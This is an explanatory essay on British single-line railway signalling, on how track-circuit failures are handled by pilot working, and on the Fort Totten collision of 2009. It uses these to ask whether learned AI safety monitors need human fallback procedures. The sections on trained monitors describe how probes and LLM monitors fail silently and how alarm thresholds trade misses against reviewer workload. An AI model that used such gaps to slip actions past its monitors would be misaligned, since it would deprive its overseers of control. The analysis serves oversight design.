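# When train detection fails on a single line, and whether AI monitors need a similar fallback

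## Background: one train at a time without a staff, and monitors that are trained

On some British branch lines, a signal, fixed logic and a few electrical detectors allow only one train at a time onto a single track. When the detectors fail, a named person, the pilot, takes over under written rules. AI developers now rely on learned monitors, which are models trained to flag danger in what another model is doing. These monitors can fail with no outward sign. The question is whether they should also be backed by both fixed rules and a procedure that people carry out.

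### The staff

A single line carries trains in both directions on one track, so the main danger is a head-on collision. Drivers cannot be relied on to prevent one by keeping watch. Pachl (2021), in *Railway Signalling Principles*, puts the friction between steel wheel and steel rail at about an eighth of what a road vehicle gets, which means that a train's braking distance can be much longer than the distance its driver can see. Two trains approaching each other need room for both braking distances, so something has to keep the second train off the line altogether.

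Victorian railways controlled access to single lines with a train staff, typically a wooden rod about 800 mm long with a brass plate naming the stretch of line it belongs to. A driver may not take a train onto that stretch without the staff. Because there is only one staff for each stretch, two drivers cannot both hold permission at once. The system works without anyone knowing where the train is.

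The drawback is that the staff may be at the wrong end. In 1876 the chairman of the London and South Western Railway blamed this for slow running between Exeter and Plymouth, where a train without the staff had to wait while a man fetched it on a horse. Railways later put a supply of identical tokens into two electrically linked machines, one at each end of the section. To keep this safe, the first token must go back into a machine before a second can come out, as *Guidelines For The Design Of Railway Infrastructure And Rolling Stock*, from CRR, the Irish rail safety regulator, describes.

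Both kinds of system depend on the object being unique and on somebody checking that it is the right one. Each of these conditions has failed at least once. In January 1918, on the Cambrian Railways in Wales, two trains collided head-on after two token machines released tokens for the same section. This happened because telephone circuits shared the wires between the machines, perhaps together with a fault from bad weather. Three years later, at Abermule on the same railway, a driver set off with a tablet (another form of token) for the wrong section, thinking it was the right one, and seventeen people died.

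The British rules still guard against having two staffs in use for one section, which could let two trains in at once. If a staff goes missing, the railway makes a replacement, and the old one then turns up, workers must lock the old one away and tell the area operations manager.

### A signal in place of the staff

The Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB) publishes the Rule Book for Britain's main-line network. RSSB's *Glossary of Railway Terminology* (2023) defines one-train working as a method of signalling a single line, with or without a staff, that permits only one train at a time. In the version without a staff, the section signal at the entrance to the line is the only authority the driver needs to enter, and the driver is not handed any object.

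A staff gives a driver permission, and its absence from the signal box shows everyone that the line is in use. The signal takes over only the first of these jobs, and the interlocking takes over the second. The interlocking is the fixed logic that stops a signal from clearing (showing "proceed") unless set conditions hold.

For an ordinary line, Pachl says those conditions must ensure that the train ahead has left the section and any safety margin beyond it, that a stop signal protects that train from behind, and, where trains run both ways, that no train is coming in the opposite direction. On a dead-end branch with one train, the only requirement is that the branch is empty. The railway can establish this without detecting trains along most of the branch, using two short detection sections at its entrance and logic that stores one fact.

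Call the two sections A and B, with A nearer the junction. Each has the value 1 when it reads clear and 0 when it reads occupied. Let R be 1 when the signaller has asked for the route, and P be 1 when the points lie correctly, their locks are on and no conflicting route is set. Let F, for "free", be the stored fact: 1 if every train that went in has come out again. Then:

**signal may clear = R AND P AND A AND B AND F**

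F goes to 0 when a train passes the signal onto A. It returns to 1 only after a train has occupied B, then A, and then cleared them in the same order, with the signal at danger (showing "stop") throughout. Here is one train going out and back.

| Moment | A | B | F | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch empty, signaller asks for the route | 1 | 1 | 1 | clears |
| Front of train passes the signal onto A | 0 | 1 | 0 | returns to danger |
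| Front reaches B | 0 | 0 | 0 | danger |
| Rear leaves A | 1 | 0 | 0 | danger |
| Rear leaves B; train is out on the branch | 1 | 1 | 0 | danger |
| Returning train reaches B | 1 | 0 | 0 | danger |
| Front reaches A | 0 | 0 | 0 | danger |
| Rear leaves B | 0 | 1 | 0 | danger |
| Rear leaves A; train is back at the junction | 1 | 1 | 1 | may clear again |

The fifth row shows why F is needed. There is a train on the branch, but both sections read clear, the points are right, and the signaller may well be asking for the route. Only F holds the signal at danger. F is the electrical counterpart of the empty hook where the staff used to hang, and a sensible designer makes sure that a loss of power leaves it at 0. The order of events matters because the release must not happen while the train is still on the branch. An outgoing train operates A and then B, so it cannot trigger a release that requires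 B and then A. Neither can a single section flickering between clear and occupied.

Real installations must meet more conditions than this. Network Rail's *Signalling Principles Handbook* (2023) sets them for new work in Britain. Its module on single line controls covers six methods, including "One-train System Without Staff". Some of the module is mandatory, and the rest is guidance that a designer must follow unless an alternative is demonstrably beneficial and no less safe.

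Another, more expensive method is to detect trains along the entire line. Where one signal box controls all of a line with such detection, CRR require only normal interlocking and a control that returns the signal to danger behind each departing train. Much less then depends on F, because a train halfway down the branch makes some section read occupied.

### How the detectors work

The most common train detector is the track circuit. Insulated joints divide the rails into separate electrical sections. In each section, a power source at one end sends a small current along one rail, through a relay (an electrically operated switch) at the far end, and back along the other rail. While the current flows, the relay's coil holds its contacts up and the section shows as clear. When a train arrives, its wheels and axles connect the two rails, and the current takes that easier path. The relay then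 loses its supply, its contacts drop, and the section shows as occupied.

A track circuit needs current to show a section as clear. If a wire breaks, the battery dies or the relay coil burns out, the contacts drop and the section reads occupied, just as if a train stood on it. Pachl calls this the closed circuit principle, under which any interruption of the current leads to the safe state. RSSB likewise defines a track circuit as a device that detects the *absence* of a train. Current at the relay is evidence that the rails are whole and nothing is bridging them. A lack of current could indicate a train or a fault, and the interlocking treats it as a train.

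The protection does not cover every failure, because detection depends on the train's wheels making good electrical contact with the rails. Dirt or heavy rust, which forms easily on a quiet branch line, can prevent that contact. The current then carries on to the relay, and the section shows as clear with a train on it.

A track circuit also cannot be much longer than about 2 km, because current leaks between the rails, so a ten-kilometre branch would need at least five of them to detect trains throughout. This is a good part of the reason for using two short sections at the mouth of the branch and a stored F.

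An axle counter instead compares the number of axles entering a section with the number leaving it. Sensors at each end count the axles passing over them, and each sensor has two contacts, so the order in which a wheel operates them shows its direction. A two-car train with eight axles raises the count to eight as it enters and returns it to zero as it leaves. If a sensor misses one axle on the way out, the count stays at one and the section reads occupied, though it is empty. Rust and dirt do not affect the count, and there is no limit on the section's length.

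An axle counter has no continuing physical evidence of whether a section is occupied. A track circuit that has lost power shows the true state of the rails again as soon as the power returns, but a counter that has lost its count cannot recover it from the track, so someone has to reset it on the basis that the section is empty. If that person is wrong, the equipment will show the line as clear while a train is on it. RSSB's *Failure of, or work on, signalling equipment* (2024) therefore requires the signaller to be sure that the line is clear and to hold the protecting signal at danger before starting a reset. Someone must also examine the line before the reset is complete. A train may carry out that examination, and if the equipment needs a train to run through the section as part of the reset, the same train can do both.

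Where the Rule Book mentions a track circuit, it includes axle counters unless it specifically excludes them.

### The rules for the driver and the signaller

Section 34.4 of RSSB's *Preparation and movement of trains* (2026), which is module TW1 of the Rule Book, has governed drivers on these lines in its present issue since 6 June 2026. A driver must not enter or foul the single line (stand so close that another train would hit) until the controlling signal clears. There are four exceptions:

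- The line is under possession, meaning that engineers have taken it over for work.
- Working by pilot is in operation.
- Modified working arrangements are in operation. These are an authorised substitute for a pilot, and signallers may not use them where trains have to run up to an obstruction and back.
- The train is going in to assist another.

The last of these deliberately breaks the principle of one train at a time. If a train fails partway along a branch, the signaller may send in a second train to retrieve it or take off its passengers, after telling the second train's driver that the section is occupied. Drivers on lines with a token or staff have the same four exceptions, plus one for certain shunting moves.

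Section 34.4 also requires the driver to tell the signaller, before leaving the section, if any part of the train is staying behind on the single line. Suppose a train goes in with ten wagons and comes out with six. As in the table above, it operates B and then A, clears both, and F returns to 1. The formula doesn't account for the other four wagons, so the signal can clear for the next train. An axle counter covering the whole branch would detect the discrepancy, because fewer axles came out than went in. On a line with only two track circuits at the mouth, the signaller depends on the driver's report to avoid sending the next train towards the wagons.

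The signaller's half of the arrangement is in module TS8. RSSB's *GERM8000 master module* (2018), a compilation of the Rule Book, prints the full text of the module's March 2014 issue. The wording has barely changed since. RSSB's *One-train working regulations* (2022) lists only two changes, replacing "pilotman" with "pilot" and updating the title of the module on pilot working. The contents list in RSSB's *GERT8000 Issue Iss 40* (2026) still gives the 2014 issue.

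Under TS8, the signaller must clear the section signal before letting a train onto the line, with the same exceptions as the driver's rule. While a train is on the line, the signaller must normally also keep 46 metres clear beyond the home signal, the stop signal where the train leaves the line. If the section signal will not clear, regulation 8.2 requires working by pilot unless modified arrangements are authorised. The listed causes are a failed or disconnected signal, a failed track circuit, a failure of other signalling or level crossing equipment, and the need to work trains up to an obstruction.

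The pilot's procedure starts when a signal cannot be cleared. When a track circuit is stuck at "occupied", A or B equals 0, the signal stays red, and the signaller knows that the procedure applies. But if a track circuit misses a train, the signal can still be cleared, and regulation 8.2 is never applied.

### Monitors that are trained

A learned monitor is a trained model that watches an AI system and flags danger. It may read the system's inputs, such as a user's request or a web page the system has opened. It may also read its outputs, such as an answer, a block of code, or a command the system is about to run. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read that too. Other monitors read the system's internal activity, the long lists of numbers that a neural network computes while producing its answer.

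The simplest monitor of internal activity is a linear probe. It takes one such list, h, multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results together with a constant b, and squashes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

**s = σ(w · h + b)**

Here w is the list of weights and σ is the squashing function. To train the probe, developers collect examples, label each one dangerous or harmless, and use an algorithm to adjust w and b until the dangerous examples score high and the harmless ones low. At the other end of the range, the monitor is a large language model that reads a full record of what the system did and returns a score for how suspicious the system's actions look. Developers may train it further on labelled records or give it written instructions.

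No one writes down the condition that triggers the alarm in either a probe or a language model monitor. The interlocking formula has five terms, and an inspector can check each of them against the track. A probe has thousands of weights and a language model has billions, and people mostly have to test them to find out what they respond to.

The monitor raises an alarm if the score s is at or above a threshold t. The alarm may block the action or send it to a person. If s is below t, the action goes ahead. The miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that score below t, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that score at or above it. Raising t can only increase the miss rate and reduce the false alarm rate, or leave them unchanged. Lowering t does the reverse, so reducing both rates requires a better monitor.

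Because dangerous actions are rare, reducing the number a monitor misses can produce a very large number of false alarms. Suppose a system performs a million actions a day, of which 100 are dangerous. With a low alarm threshold, the monitor misses 5% of the dangerous actions and flags 1% of the harmless ones, which gives 5 misses and about 10,000 false alarms a day. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, the developer needs about a hundred full-time reviewers. Raising the threshold until the false alarm rate falls to 0.1% reduces that to about ten reviewers, but might raise the miss rate to 20%. The monitor would then miss 20 dangerous actions a day, a number set largely by how many reviewers the developer decided to pay for.

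Part of the track circuit's design is easy to apply to AI monitors. A developer can require a fresh score before each action, so that a monitor that has crashed or lost its connection stops the system, much as a broken wire drops the relay. This requirement doesn't help with a silent miss, in which the monitor runs normally but gives a dangerous action a score of 0.03, the same score it gives thousands of harmless ones.

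## Telling which way train detection has failed

The signaller cannot see most of a branch line, so they rely on a panel that shows each track circuit as occupied or clear. Either reading can be right or wrong, which gives four cases.

| | Train on the track circuit | No train on the track circuit |
|---|---|---|
| **Shows occupied** | Correct | Right-side failure: trains stop for no reason |
| **Shows clear** | Wrong-side failure: a second train may get a proceed signal | Correct |

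The signaller knows which row applies but not which column. When a circuit wrongly reads clear, nothing on the panel looks amiss.

Module TS11 of the British Rule Book covers right-side failures in regulation 16 and wrong-side failures in regulation 15. Neither regulation has changed since December 2024. RSSB reissued the module a year later but changed only the section on signallers' responsibilities. RSSB's *GERT8000 Rule Book Module Issue History* (2026) lists that issue as current from June 2026.

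### Shows occupied, but the line is clear

Regulation 16 applies when a track circuit fails to clear after a train has passed, or shows occupied for some other reason. The signaller must arrange for someone to examine the line and, on a single line, must also introduce working by pilot. RSSB allows exceptions where the signal box's special instructions authorise one, or where the line uses tokens and the driver is holding the token. The second exception cannot apply on a one-train line without a staff.

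The examination is necessary because an occupied reading may be correct. A train could be on the circuit, an earlier train could have left wagons behind, or a broken rail could have interrupted the current. The signaller may authorise drivers to pass over the circuit only after someone has reported that nothing is obstructing the line.

The fault may also lie in the panel, which only displays a copy of what the interlocking is using. If a circuit shows occupied but the signal can still clear, regulation 5.2 gives the signaller a way to check:

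1. Make sure that the last train has passed through the section.
2. Stop the next train, and tell its driver to proceed at caution once the signal clears and to report what each signal showed.
3. Confirm that every signal was correct, that the signal returned to danger behind the train, and that nothing indicates a failed electronic link.

If all of this holds, the signaller may treat the fault as affecting only the indications and run trains normally. The interlocking would not have cleared the signal if it had registered the circuit as occupied, so the error must be in the display.

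When the interlocking itself has the wrong reading, a signalling technician may release some controls that a failed circuit is holding, for example to free a set of points. But if a track circuit or axle counter failure is holding a signal at danger, the signaller must not ask for a release that would let it show proceed. The signal stays at danger, and trains pass it on a person's authority.

### Shows clear, but a train is there

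Regulation 15 applies when a train or vehicle fails to operate a track circuit, but it gives no method for finding out that this has happened. On a line with detection throughout, a signaller might notice the failure if a train disappears from the panel and reappears one section further on, or if a driver phones from a place where the panel shows no train. Otherwise the failure can easily go unnoticed.

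A signaller who learns that a track circuit has failed to detect a train must immediately put signals to danger to protect both the train and the faulty circuit. The signaller must also tell Operations Control about the failure and when the previous train passed over the circuit. The signaller then arranges for the train to stop at the first available location to be examined, since the cause may be in the train rather than the track.

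The circuit remains suspect until a signalling technician confirms that it is reliable. In the meantime, before each train passes over it, the signaller must make sure that the previous train has gone beyond the next stop signal and the safety margin past it. The signaller must also put conflicting signals to danger and hold the points in position with their individual controls, because the interlocking normally uses track circuits to lock points underneath a train and cannot do so if the circuit fails to detect the train.

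Regulation 15 does not require the signaller to appoint a pilot on single lines under track circuit block, a method of signalling for lines with train detection throughout. The signaller instead follows regulation 3.5 of RSSB's *Track circuit block regulations*, which includes instructions for signalling trains by bell or telephone.

A pilot is normally used after a right-side failure, which only stops trains, but not after a wrong-side failure, even though that could put two trains on the same track. This is probably because a right-side failure leaves drivers without a signal to authorise them, so something has to replace it. After a wrong-side failure the signal still works, and a signaller who knows about the fault can keep it at danger until the previous train is accounted for.

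A failure is most dangerous before anyone knows about it. A right-side failure stops the first train that needs the signal. For a wrong-side failure, suppose each passing train has a fixed, independent chance q of leading someone to notice the fault and act on it. On average, 1/q trains will then run over the circuit, including the one that exposes the fault. If q is one in a hundred, the average is a hundred trains.

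### Which rules apply on a one-train line

Track circuit block and one-train working are different methods, even though both use track circuits. GlobalSpec, a standards catalogue, shows that Network Rail's module on single line controls, which covers the one-train system, excludes track circuit block. RSSB likewise keeps the regulations for the two methods in separate modules. For a one-train line without a staff, this means:

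- Regulation 16 applies, including the pilot, unless the special instructions authorise an exemption. Regulation 8.2 of TS8 leads to the same result, because the section signal will not clear.
- The immediate actions in regulation 15 apply, as they are not restricted to any one method of signalling.
- The provision that makes a pilot unnecessary does not apply, because it is for track circuit block lines only.

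Regulation 15 exempts one kind of line from having a pilot, but it contains no instruction to appoint one on the other kinds. Regulation 8.2 of TS8 does not fill this gap, because the section signal can often still clear after a missed train. A prudent signaller would treat a circuit that misses trains as a failed track circuit and ask for a pilot. The wording does not clearly require this, so the special instructions for a one-train signal box would ideally state whether a pilot is needed.

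Two branches that look alike can fall under different rules. GlobalSpec's *SSI Data Preparation* (2004), an entry for a Network Rail document on one-train working, gives an axle counter as the preferred alternative to one-train working on a branch, because it lets signallers extend track circuit block from the adjoining lines. One-train working is still necessary where the number of vehicles may change while a train is on the branch, as happens with freight, because the axle count would not return to zero.

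On a one-train line, the effect of a missed train also depends on which way the train is going. In the scheme with sections A and B and the stored fact F, if A misses a train on its way in, F never goes to 0. B may detect the train and hold the signal at danger for a few seconds, but once the train is past B, the signal can clear for a second train, which is a wrong-side failure. If either section misses the train on its way out, the release sequence is incomplete, so F stays at 0 and the signal will not clear. This is a right-side failure.

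A designer can deal with the first case by setting F to 0 when the signal clears, rather than when A detects the train. But if a signaller clears the signal for a train that then doesn't run, the branch stays locked until somebody releases it.

Misses on both sections are harder to guard against. Suppose A stops detecting an outgoing train and then detects it again, and B then stops detecting the train until its rear has left A. The readings follow the same order as for a returning train, so F goes to 1 with the train still on the branch. This sequence is unlikely, but the two misses aren't independent if the same rust lies on both sections. The arrangement in GlobalSpec's 2004 entry uses a sequence of three detectors, which makes misses less likely to produce the same readings as a returning train.

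### Fort Totten, 2009

On 22 June 2009, near Fort Totten station in Washington, D.C., a Metrorail train ran into the back of a stopped train that the track circuit had failed to detect. The collision killed nine people, including the operator of the moving train, and sent 52 to hospital. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), explains how the failure arose and why it lasted.

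Metrorail was very different from a British branch line, because it had double track and its trains ran under automatic control. Its track circuits worked on the same principle, but the relay responded to a coded signal. A transmitter sent this signal into the rails at one end of each section, and a receiver picked it up at the other.

At Fort Totten, a transmitter was also generating stray pulses, which reached the receiver through the metal equipment rack instead of the rails. The pulses were synchronized with the real signal and strong enough to keep the relay energized. When investigators examined the relay after the collision, it still indicated that the section was clear, although both trains were standing on it.

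The trouble began on 17 June, when a crew replaced one of the circuit's impedance bonds, the devices that connect it to the rails, with one from another manufacturer. To make the relay pick up when the track was clear, they had to raise the transmitter's power from 30% to 55%. That happened to be a setting at which the circuit missed trains, though in the NTSB's later tests the stray pulses caused no loss of detection at 30% or 60%.

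From then until the collision, the circuit failed to detect almost every train. Going by the usual timetables, more than a thousand trains must have crossed it in those five days. They came to no harm because of the way Metrorail controlled their speed. It sent each train its permitted speed through the track circuit beneath it, but only if that circuit read as occupied. A train that the circuit missed received no speed command, which its equipment treated as a limit of 0 mph. The train slowed down, coasted onto the next circuit, was detected again and carried on.

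The operator of train 214 was following another train closely and entered the faulty section at about 25 mph, although the permitted speed was 45 mph. When the speed command vanished, the train stopped entirely within the section instead of coasting through. Train 112, behind it, had also stopped, but 39 seconds later it received a command for 55 mph because the track ahead read clear. Its operator applied the emergency brake too late to avoid hitting train 214.

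Treating a lost command as 0 mph is a fail-safe measure that works well for most faults, but here it stopped a train in the one section where the system could not detect it.

### Warnings at Fort Totten

The crew that changed the bond noticed that the circuit was "bobbing", or switching repeatedly between clear and occupied with no train present. It had done this intermittently since another bond replacement in December 2007. The crew stayed to watch two trains pass and believed that the circuit had detected both, though the recorded data show that it missed the first. They reported the bobbing and went off duty. The maintenance control centre opened a work order at 6:50 that morning, but nobody acted on it before the collision. The order had no incident ticket attached, so it never appeared on the lists that managers reviewed.

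A second crew, who did not know about the work order, then ran a routine test. They placed a resistor across the rails, ten feet inside the transmitter end, to imitate a train's wheels. The circuit detected it. The NTSB later found that this was the only one of three test positions where detection was reliable. The circuit missed the resistor completely in the middle of the section and detected it only intermittently at the receiver end.

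Both crews saw the bobbing, a right-side fault, on a circuit that also had a wrong-side fault. False occupation was familiar and usually harmless, and it gave them an explanation for the odd behaviour other than an undetected train. The first crew's supervisor told investigators that technicians should shut down a circuit they had a problem with, but that "the mentality now is move trains" and he knew of no case where they had shut one down for bobbing or a failed test.

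The control centre's computer also compared each circuit with its neighbours and raised a "failed vacant" alarm when one read clear but the pattern suggested a train was there. The network produced about 3,000 of these alarms a week and about 5,000 "failed occupied" alarms, with most of both coming from roughly 100 of its 3,000 circuits. The transit authority had classed them as minor, so the software deleted any alarm that a controller had not acknowledged within 60 seconds. NTSB concluded that so many alarms would have thoroughly desensitised the controllers, who could not have been expected to foresee the collision. Brief losses of speed commands were common, so train operators had no reason to be suspicious either.

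The authority had seen a similar failure four years earlier. In June 2005, a circuit near Rosslyn station failed to detect two stopped trains, one after the other, during the evening rush. The operators of the trains behind them braked by hand and estimated that they stopped about 50 feet and 20 feet short. Engineers did not find the cause at the time, but they developed two safeguards. The first was a test in the middle of the circuit as well as at the end. The second was a program that searched past records for any circuit that went clear less than three seconds after the next one became occupied. Even a four-car train could not leave a section that quickly, so the circuit had probably stopped detecting the train.

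Neither the new test nor the program became routine. None of the technicians NTSB interviewed was familiar with the test. The engineers had recommended running the program once a month, but a senior official could find no records that anyone had. NTSB included the failure to adopt the test across the system in the probable cause, along with the faulty electronics, because the test would have identified the circuit before the accident.

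Calling a pilot, or the American equivalent, depends on somebody deciding that detection has failed. At Fort Totten, people had the evidence to decide this but did not. Silent misses by AI monitors raise the same difficulty. During the investigation, the NTSB recommended that the authority analyse its track occupancy data in real time and raise an alert whenever a train disappeared from the data. The authority first worked on reducing the false alarms.

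### Distrusting a circuit in advance

Poor electrical contact between the wheels and rails is a more common reason for missing a train than stray pulses, which are rarely the cause. Rust on a quiet line can cause poor contact, as can fallen leaves in autumn, which passing wheels crush into a hard film that insulates the rail. Light vehicles are harder to detect because they press less firmly on the rails, so a small maintenance machine may fail to break through a film that a locomotive would.

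Signallers can anticipate many of these cases. Regulation 15 does not apply to vehicles that cannot be relied on to operate track circuits, or where the signaller has already stopped relying on a track circuit because of the condition of the rails. RSSB's *General signalling regulations* (2024) has separate regulations for such trains and for line-proving trains.

Regulation 15.3 deals with rails that have been out of use. It applies when a train fails to operate a track circuit on a line that has had no traffic for a considerable time, or when the train is the first one through after engineers have had possession of the line. The train must also have operated track circuits elsewhere, which suggests that its wheels are not the cause. The signaller then doesn't have to stop the train for examination or carry out the rest of the full procedure. They must still report the failure, keep trains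 apart, protect each one with signals at danger, hold the points and watch the circuit as each train passes over it. The circuit is treated as suspect until a train has operated it correctly.

This is a lighter response to a likely case of rust, and somebody still has to notice the first miss. Sydney's rules can apply before any miss. RailSafe's *NGE 220 Unreliable track-circuit operation* (2018) requires signallers to treat a circuit as unreliable after 72 hours without rail traffic, though the responsible signal engineer may set a longer or shorter period for particular stretches. Signallers must also do so as soon as a qualified worker reports a suspected fault.

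Signallers in Sydney must respond more strictly when a circuit may have missed a train than when it shows a false occupation. They set the signals into the affected section to stop and apply blocking facilities so that nobody clears the signals by mistake. No one may use the affected signalling equipment until a maintenance representative has tested and certified it. RailSafe also requires certification for a false occupation, but trains can run under other rules in the meantime.

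The 72-hour rule would suit a branch with trains only at weekends. By Saturday morning the branch's circuits have been idle for more than five days, so the signaller would know to distrust them before the first train arrived. The British regulation leaves "a considerable time" undefined. But a time limit cannot identify every wrong-side failure. The circuit at Fort Totten typically carried more than 250 trains each weekday, so no rule based on disuse would have applied to it.

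## Running trains with a pilot, step by step

After a signaller decides that train detection on a single line has failed, trains can still run, but people have to do the checks that the signalling did automatically. Module P2 of the Rule Book covers working by pilot, and parts of TS1 and TS11 cover examining the line and dealing with the failed equipment. RSSB's *Working single and bi-directional lines by pilot* (2025), in force since December 2025, revised parts of P2 but kept its main forms and general layout from ten years earlier. None of the changes in RSSB's *Rule Book Briefing Leaflet* (2026) affects P2.

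The usual case on a one-train branch without a staff is a track circuit stuck at "occupied".

### Stopping trains and examining the line

The signaller leaves the section signal at danger and puts a reminder appliance on its control. The appliance is a cap, collar or on-screen marker that stops the signaller, or whoever takes over the shift, from operating the control out of habit. The signaller also reports the failure to Operations Control, the office that manages incidents, and records it in the Train Register, the signal box's log.

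The occupied reading may be correct, so the signaller must next account for the last train. On a dead-end branch, that train comes back to the junction, where somebody has to check that the red tail lamp is on the last vehicle. If it is, no part of the train has been left on the branch.

Somebody must then examine the affected stretch, unless the signaller is already sure that nothing is obstructing it. RSSB accepts three methods: the signaller can look if the stretch is in view, a competent person can go and check it, or a train driver can examine it while passing over it. A train must not be used if anyone has reported a broken rail, subsidence or certain kinds of bridge damage, because it could derail. An engineer must examine the stretch instead.

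If a train is to examine the line, the signaller stops it at the signal and asks the driver whether the line looks clear as far as they can see. The signaller and driver agree which stretch needs examining and where the driver will report from. The driver then passes the signal at danger and proceeds at caution, at no more than 10 mph through any tunnel.

The order of steps depends on how the line is examined. A person on foot can examine it while everyone waits for the pilot. An examination by train has to wait until the signaller has introduced working by pilot, which on a single line must happen before the first train goes over the failed circuit. The first train therefore often carries the pilot in the cab and is used to examine the line.

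### Appointing the pilot and filling in the forms

Network Rail's area operations manager, not the signallers, appoints the pilot. This matters most on a line with a signal box at each end, where two signallers acting separately might each appoint a pilot. The pilot wears a red armlet on the left arm so that drivers can identify them. The mandatory classroom course for pilots, Network Rail's *Auxiliary Operating Duties*, lasts one day and is followed by a programme of further learning.

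The pilot and every signaller involved first agree when the arrangements start, which signals drivers will pass at danger, which signals drivers must still obey, and what to do about level crossings. At the agreed time, and only when the line is clear, the pilot completes and signs form RT3154. The pilot dictates it to each signaller who controls an entrance to the line. Each signaller writes it down on a separate form, RT3155, and the pilot adds the signaller's name to the RT3154.

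London's Elizabeth line has a similar form for working trains up to an obstruction. TfL's *Pilot's Form for Working of CBTC Lines* (2023) has spaces for who appointed the pilot, the two limits of the working, each signaller's name, the time of each dictation and the time when working by pilot began. Dictation is slow, but it makes two people go through the same limits aloud. If one of them has the wrong stretch of line in mind, they have a good chance of finding out before a train moves.

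If the pilot cannot contact one of the signal boxes, they must go there in person, but not by train, because the train would be on the single line before the arrangements that protect it were complete.

### Setting the points and authorising each train

If the panel shows the points correctly set and locked for the branch, nobody needs to touch them. If it doesn't, the signaller sends a points operator to the site for a simple failure, or a route-setting agent for a complex one. This person reports which way the points lie and whether they are damaged, and moves them by hand if necessary. If the panel still cannot confirm the points' position, they also secure the points. If the points could divert the train, they fit a clip, which clamps the moving rail in place, and a scotch, a wedge that stops the rail from moving across. If the train is coming from the other direction, they fit only the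 scotch.

The signaller records the operator's name, employer and time of arrival in the Train Register. In a complex failure, the agent also writes the required positions on a point-setting form, and the signaller must be satisfied that the form is right before the agent moves any points. These checks guard against sending a train the wrong way and points moving under it.

The pilot must authorise every train entering the line in person, after first getting the signaller's permission. The signaller knows about other trains at the junction, the state of the points and any work on the line, and the pilot controls access to the branch. The pilot tells the driver why the arrangements are in force and, if the signal will not clear, instructs the driver to pass it at danger. The driver must identify the pilot, understand the instructions and have the pilot's authority in person.

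On most lines the pilot also gives the driver a written ticket, RT3156. A train entering a one-train line does not need one because the pilot travels with it. The signaller logs when each train enters and leaves, even at signal boxes that do not normally record these times.

After each train comes out, somebody should confirm that it is complete. Regulation 16.3 of TS11 lets the signaller send another train over the failed circuit on any of three conditions:

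- The signaller can make sure that the line is clear after each train.
- A competent person reports that each train has passed complete with its tail lamp.
- The pilot accompanies every train, where the signaller cannot confirm that each one leaves complete.

The third condition is weaker than the other two. A pilot in the leading cab knows that the front of the train has come back, but has to walk to the other end to check that the rear has too. On a one-train line the pilot accompanies every train, so a signaller could satisfy regulation 16.3 without anyone looking at a tail lamp. The risk is small with a two-car passenger train but larger with a string of wagons. On a branch with freight, it would be sensible for local instructions to require a tail lamp check.

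### Returning to normal

Only the pilot can end working by pilot. When the last train is clear of the line, the pilot tells each signaller that the arrangements are withdrawn, cancels the RT3154, instructs each signaller to cancel their RT3155, and gets an assurance that they have done so. The signaller makes a final entry in the Train Register.

A repair does not by itself end the arrangements. If it did, a signaller at one end of the line might start using the signals again while the pilot was authorising a train at the other end.

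Sometimes a circuit recovers before the technician arrives. RSSB lets the signaller trust a circuit that has been switching between occupied and clear once at least three trains have passed over it and it has worked properly for each train and between them. This test is better at catching a circuit that still fails often than at showing that the fault has been fixed. If a fault shows up on one train in ten, independently each time, the circuit will still work properly for three trains in a row 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

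### Why there must be only one pilot

The pilot does the job of a token. On a one-train branch, the pilot must be at the junction to authorise each train to enter, and must then ride on that train. While a train is on the branch, the pilot is in its cab and not at the junction, so nobody can authorise a second train. This protection doesn't depend on what the panel shows or what the signaller remembers. It fails if there are two pilots, because one can authorise a train at the junction while the other is out on the branch.

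On a through line between two signal boxes, the pilot does not always have to ride on every train. The pilot may give a driver a ticket and follow on a later train in the same direction. No train can come the other way until the pilot has followed the other trains to the far end, which prevents head-on collisions. The signallers must prevent one train from running into the back of another by confirming that each has arrived before the next sets off. If a signaller cannot make sure that the line is clear after each train, or if the signal boxes lose all communication, the pilot must ride on every train.

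As with the Victorian staff, the next train has to wait if the pilot is at the other end of the single line.

Under regulation 16.1 of TS11, a driver who holds a token needs no pilot, which shows that the pilot does much the same job as the token. On a token line, the driver already holds an object that no other driver can have, so a failed circuit removes only the evidence that nothing is in the way, and examining the line replaces that evidence. On a line that normally runs without tokens, the circuit also helped keep a second train out, so when it fails the railway needs a pilot to take the token's place.

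On some token lines, RSSB's *Rule Book Master Manual* (2018) lets the signaller use a token instead of a pilot when the token machines fail, if a token is available and trains can run under the rules for a line with a staff. The signaller tells each driver to treat the token as a staff and not to put it in a machine.

Where a token line does need a pilot, the pilot must make sure the token is out of use, either back in its machine or secured. If a lost token is found while a pilot is working, it goes to the pilot, who cancels working by pilot before the token goes back in the machine. Otherwise the line would have two valid permissions at once.

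The rules on changing over pilots have the same purpose. The new pilot signs the form, and the outgoing pilot tells each signaller the new pilot's name. From then on, the outgoing pilot may not ride in the driving cab of any train over that line, presumably because a driver might mistake their presence for authority to proceed. There may be two pilots only when an obstruction splits the line, and each then works trains up to the obstruction and back on one side.

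There is an exception when a train fails, because the pilot may be stranded on it. The signaller may then authorise an assisting train to enter the single line without the pilot present, but must get the pilot's permission first.

RailSafe describes Sydney's pilot staff working, which uses both a pilot and a physical staff that must be at the entrance to the section before a train may go in. Britain's modified working arrangements use neither. A responsible person named in the signal box's instructions authorises each movement individually, the signaller checks that the line is clear, and the train may go no faster than 50 mph. This is quicker to set up because nobody has to travel to the junction, but knowing that the line is clear then depends on accurate checks and records. When there is a pilot, the pilot's location must also be consistent with the line being clear.

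### What the interlocking still does

In the interlocking formula from the background section, the signal clears only if R, P, A, B and F are all 1. If A is stuck at 0, the signal stays at danger, but most of the equipment still works. People have to establish only the conditions that the interlocking no longer can.

| Condition | Normal source | Source while A is stuck at "occupied" |
|---|---|---|
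| R: a train should go | Signaller asks for the route | Signaller gives the pilot permission |
| P: points set, locked, no conflict | Interlocking | Signaller reads the panel, or an operator reports from the site |
| A: first section clear | Track circuit | Someone examines the line, then confirms that each train has left |
| B: second section clear | Track circuit | Track circuit, as before |
| F: branch empty | Stored fact | Pilot is at the junction, and the last train came out complete |

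A circuit that falsely shows a train can cause the interlocking to lock the points in the wrong position. The signaller can have the points freed, and may also ask under regulation 4.1 for a route to be released so that other trains can run clear of the failure.

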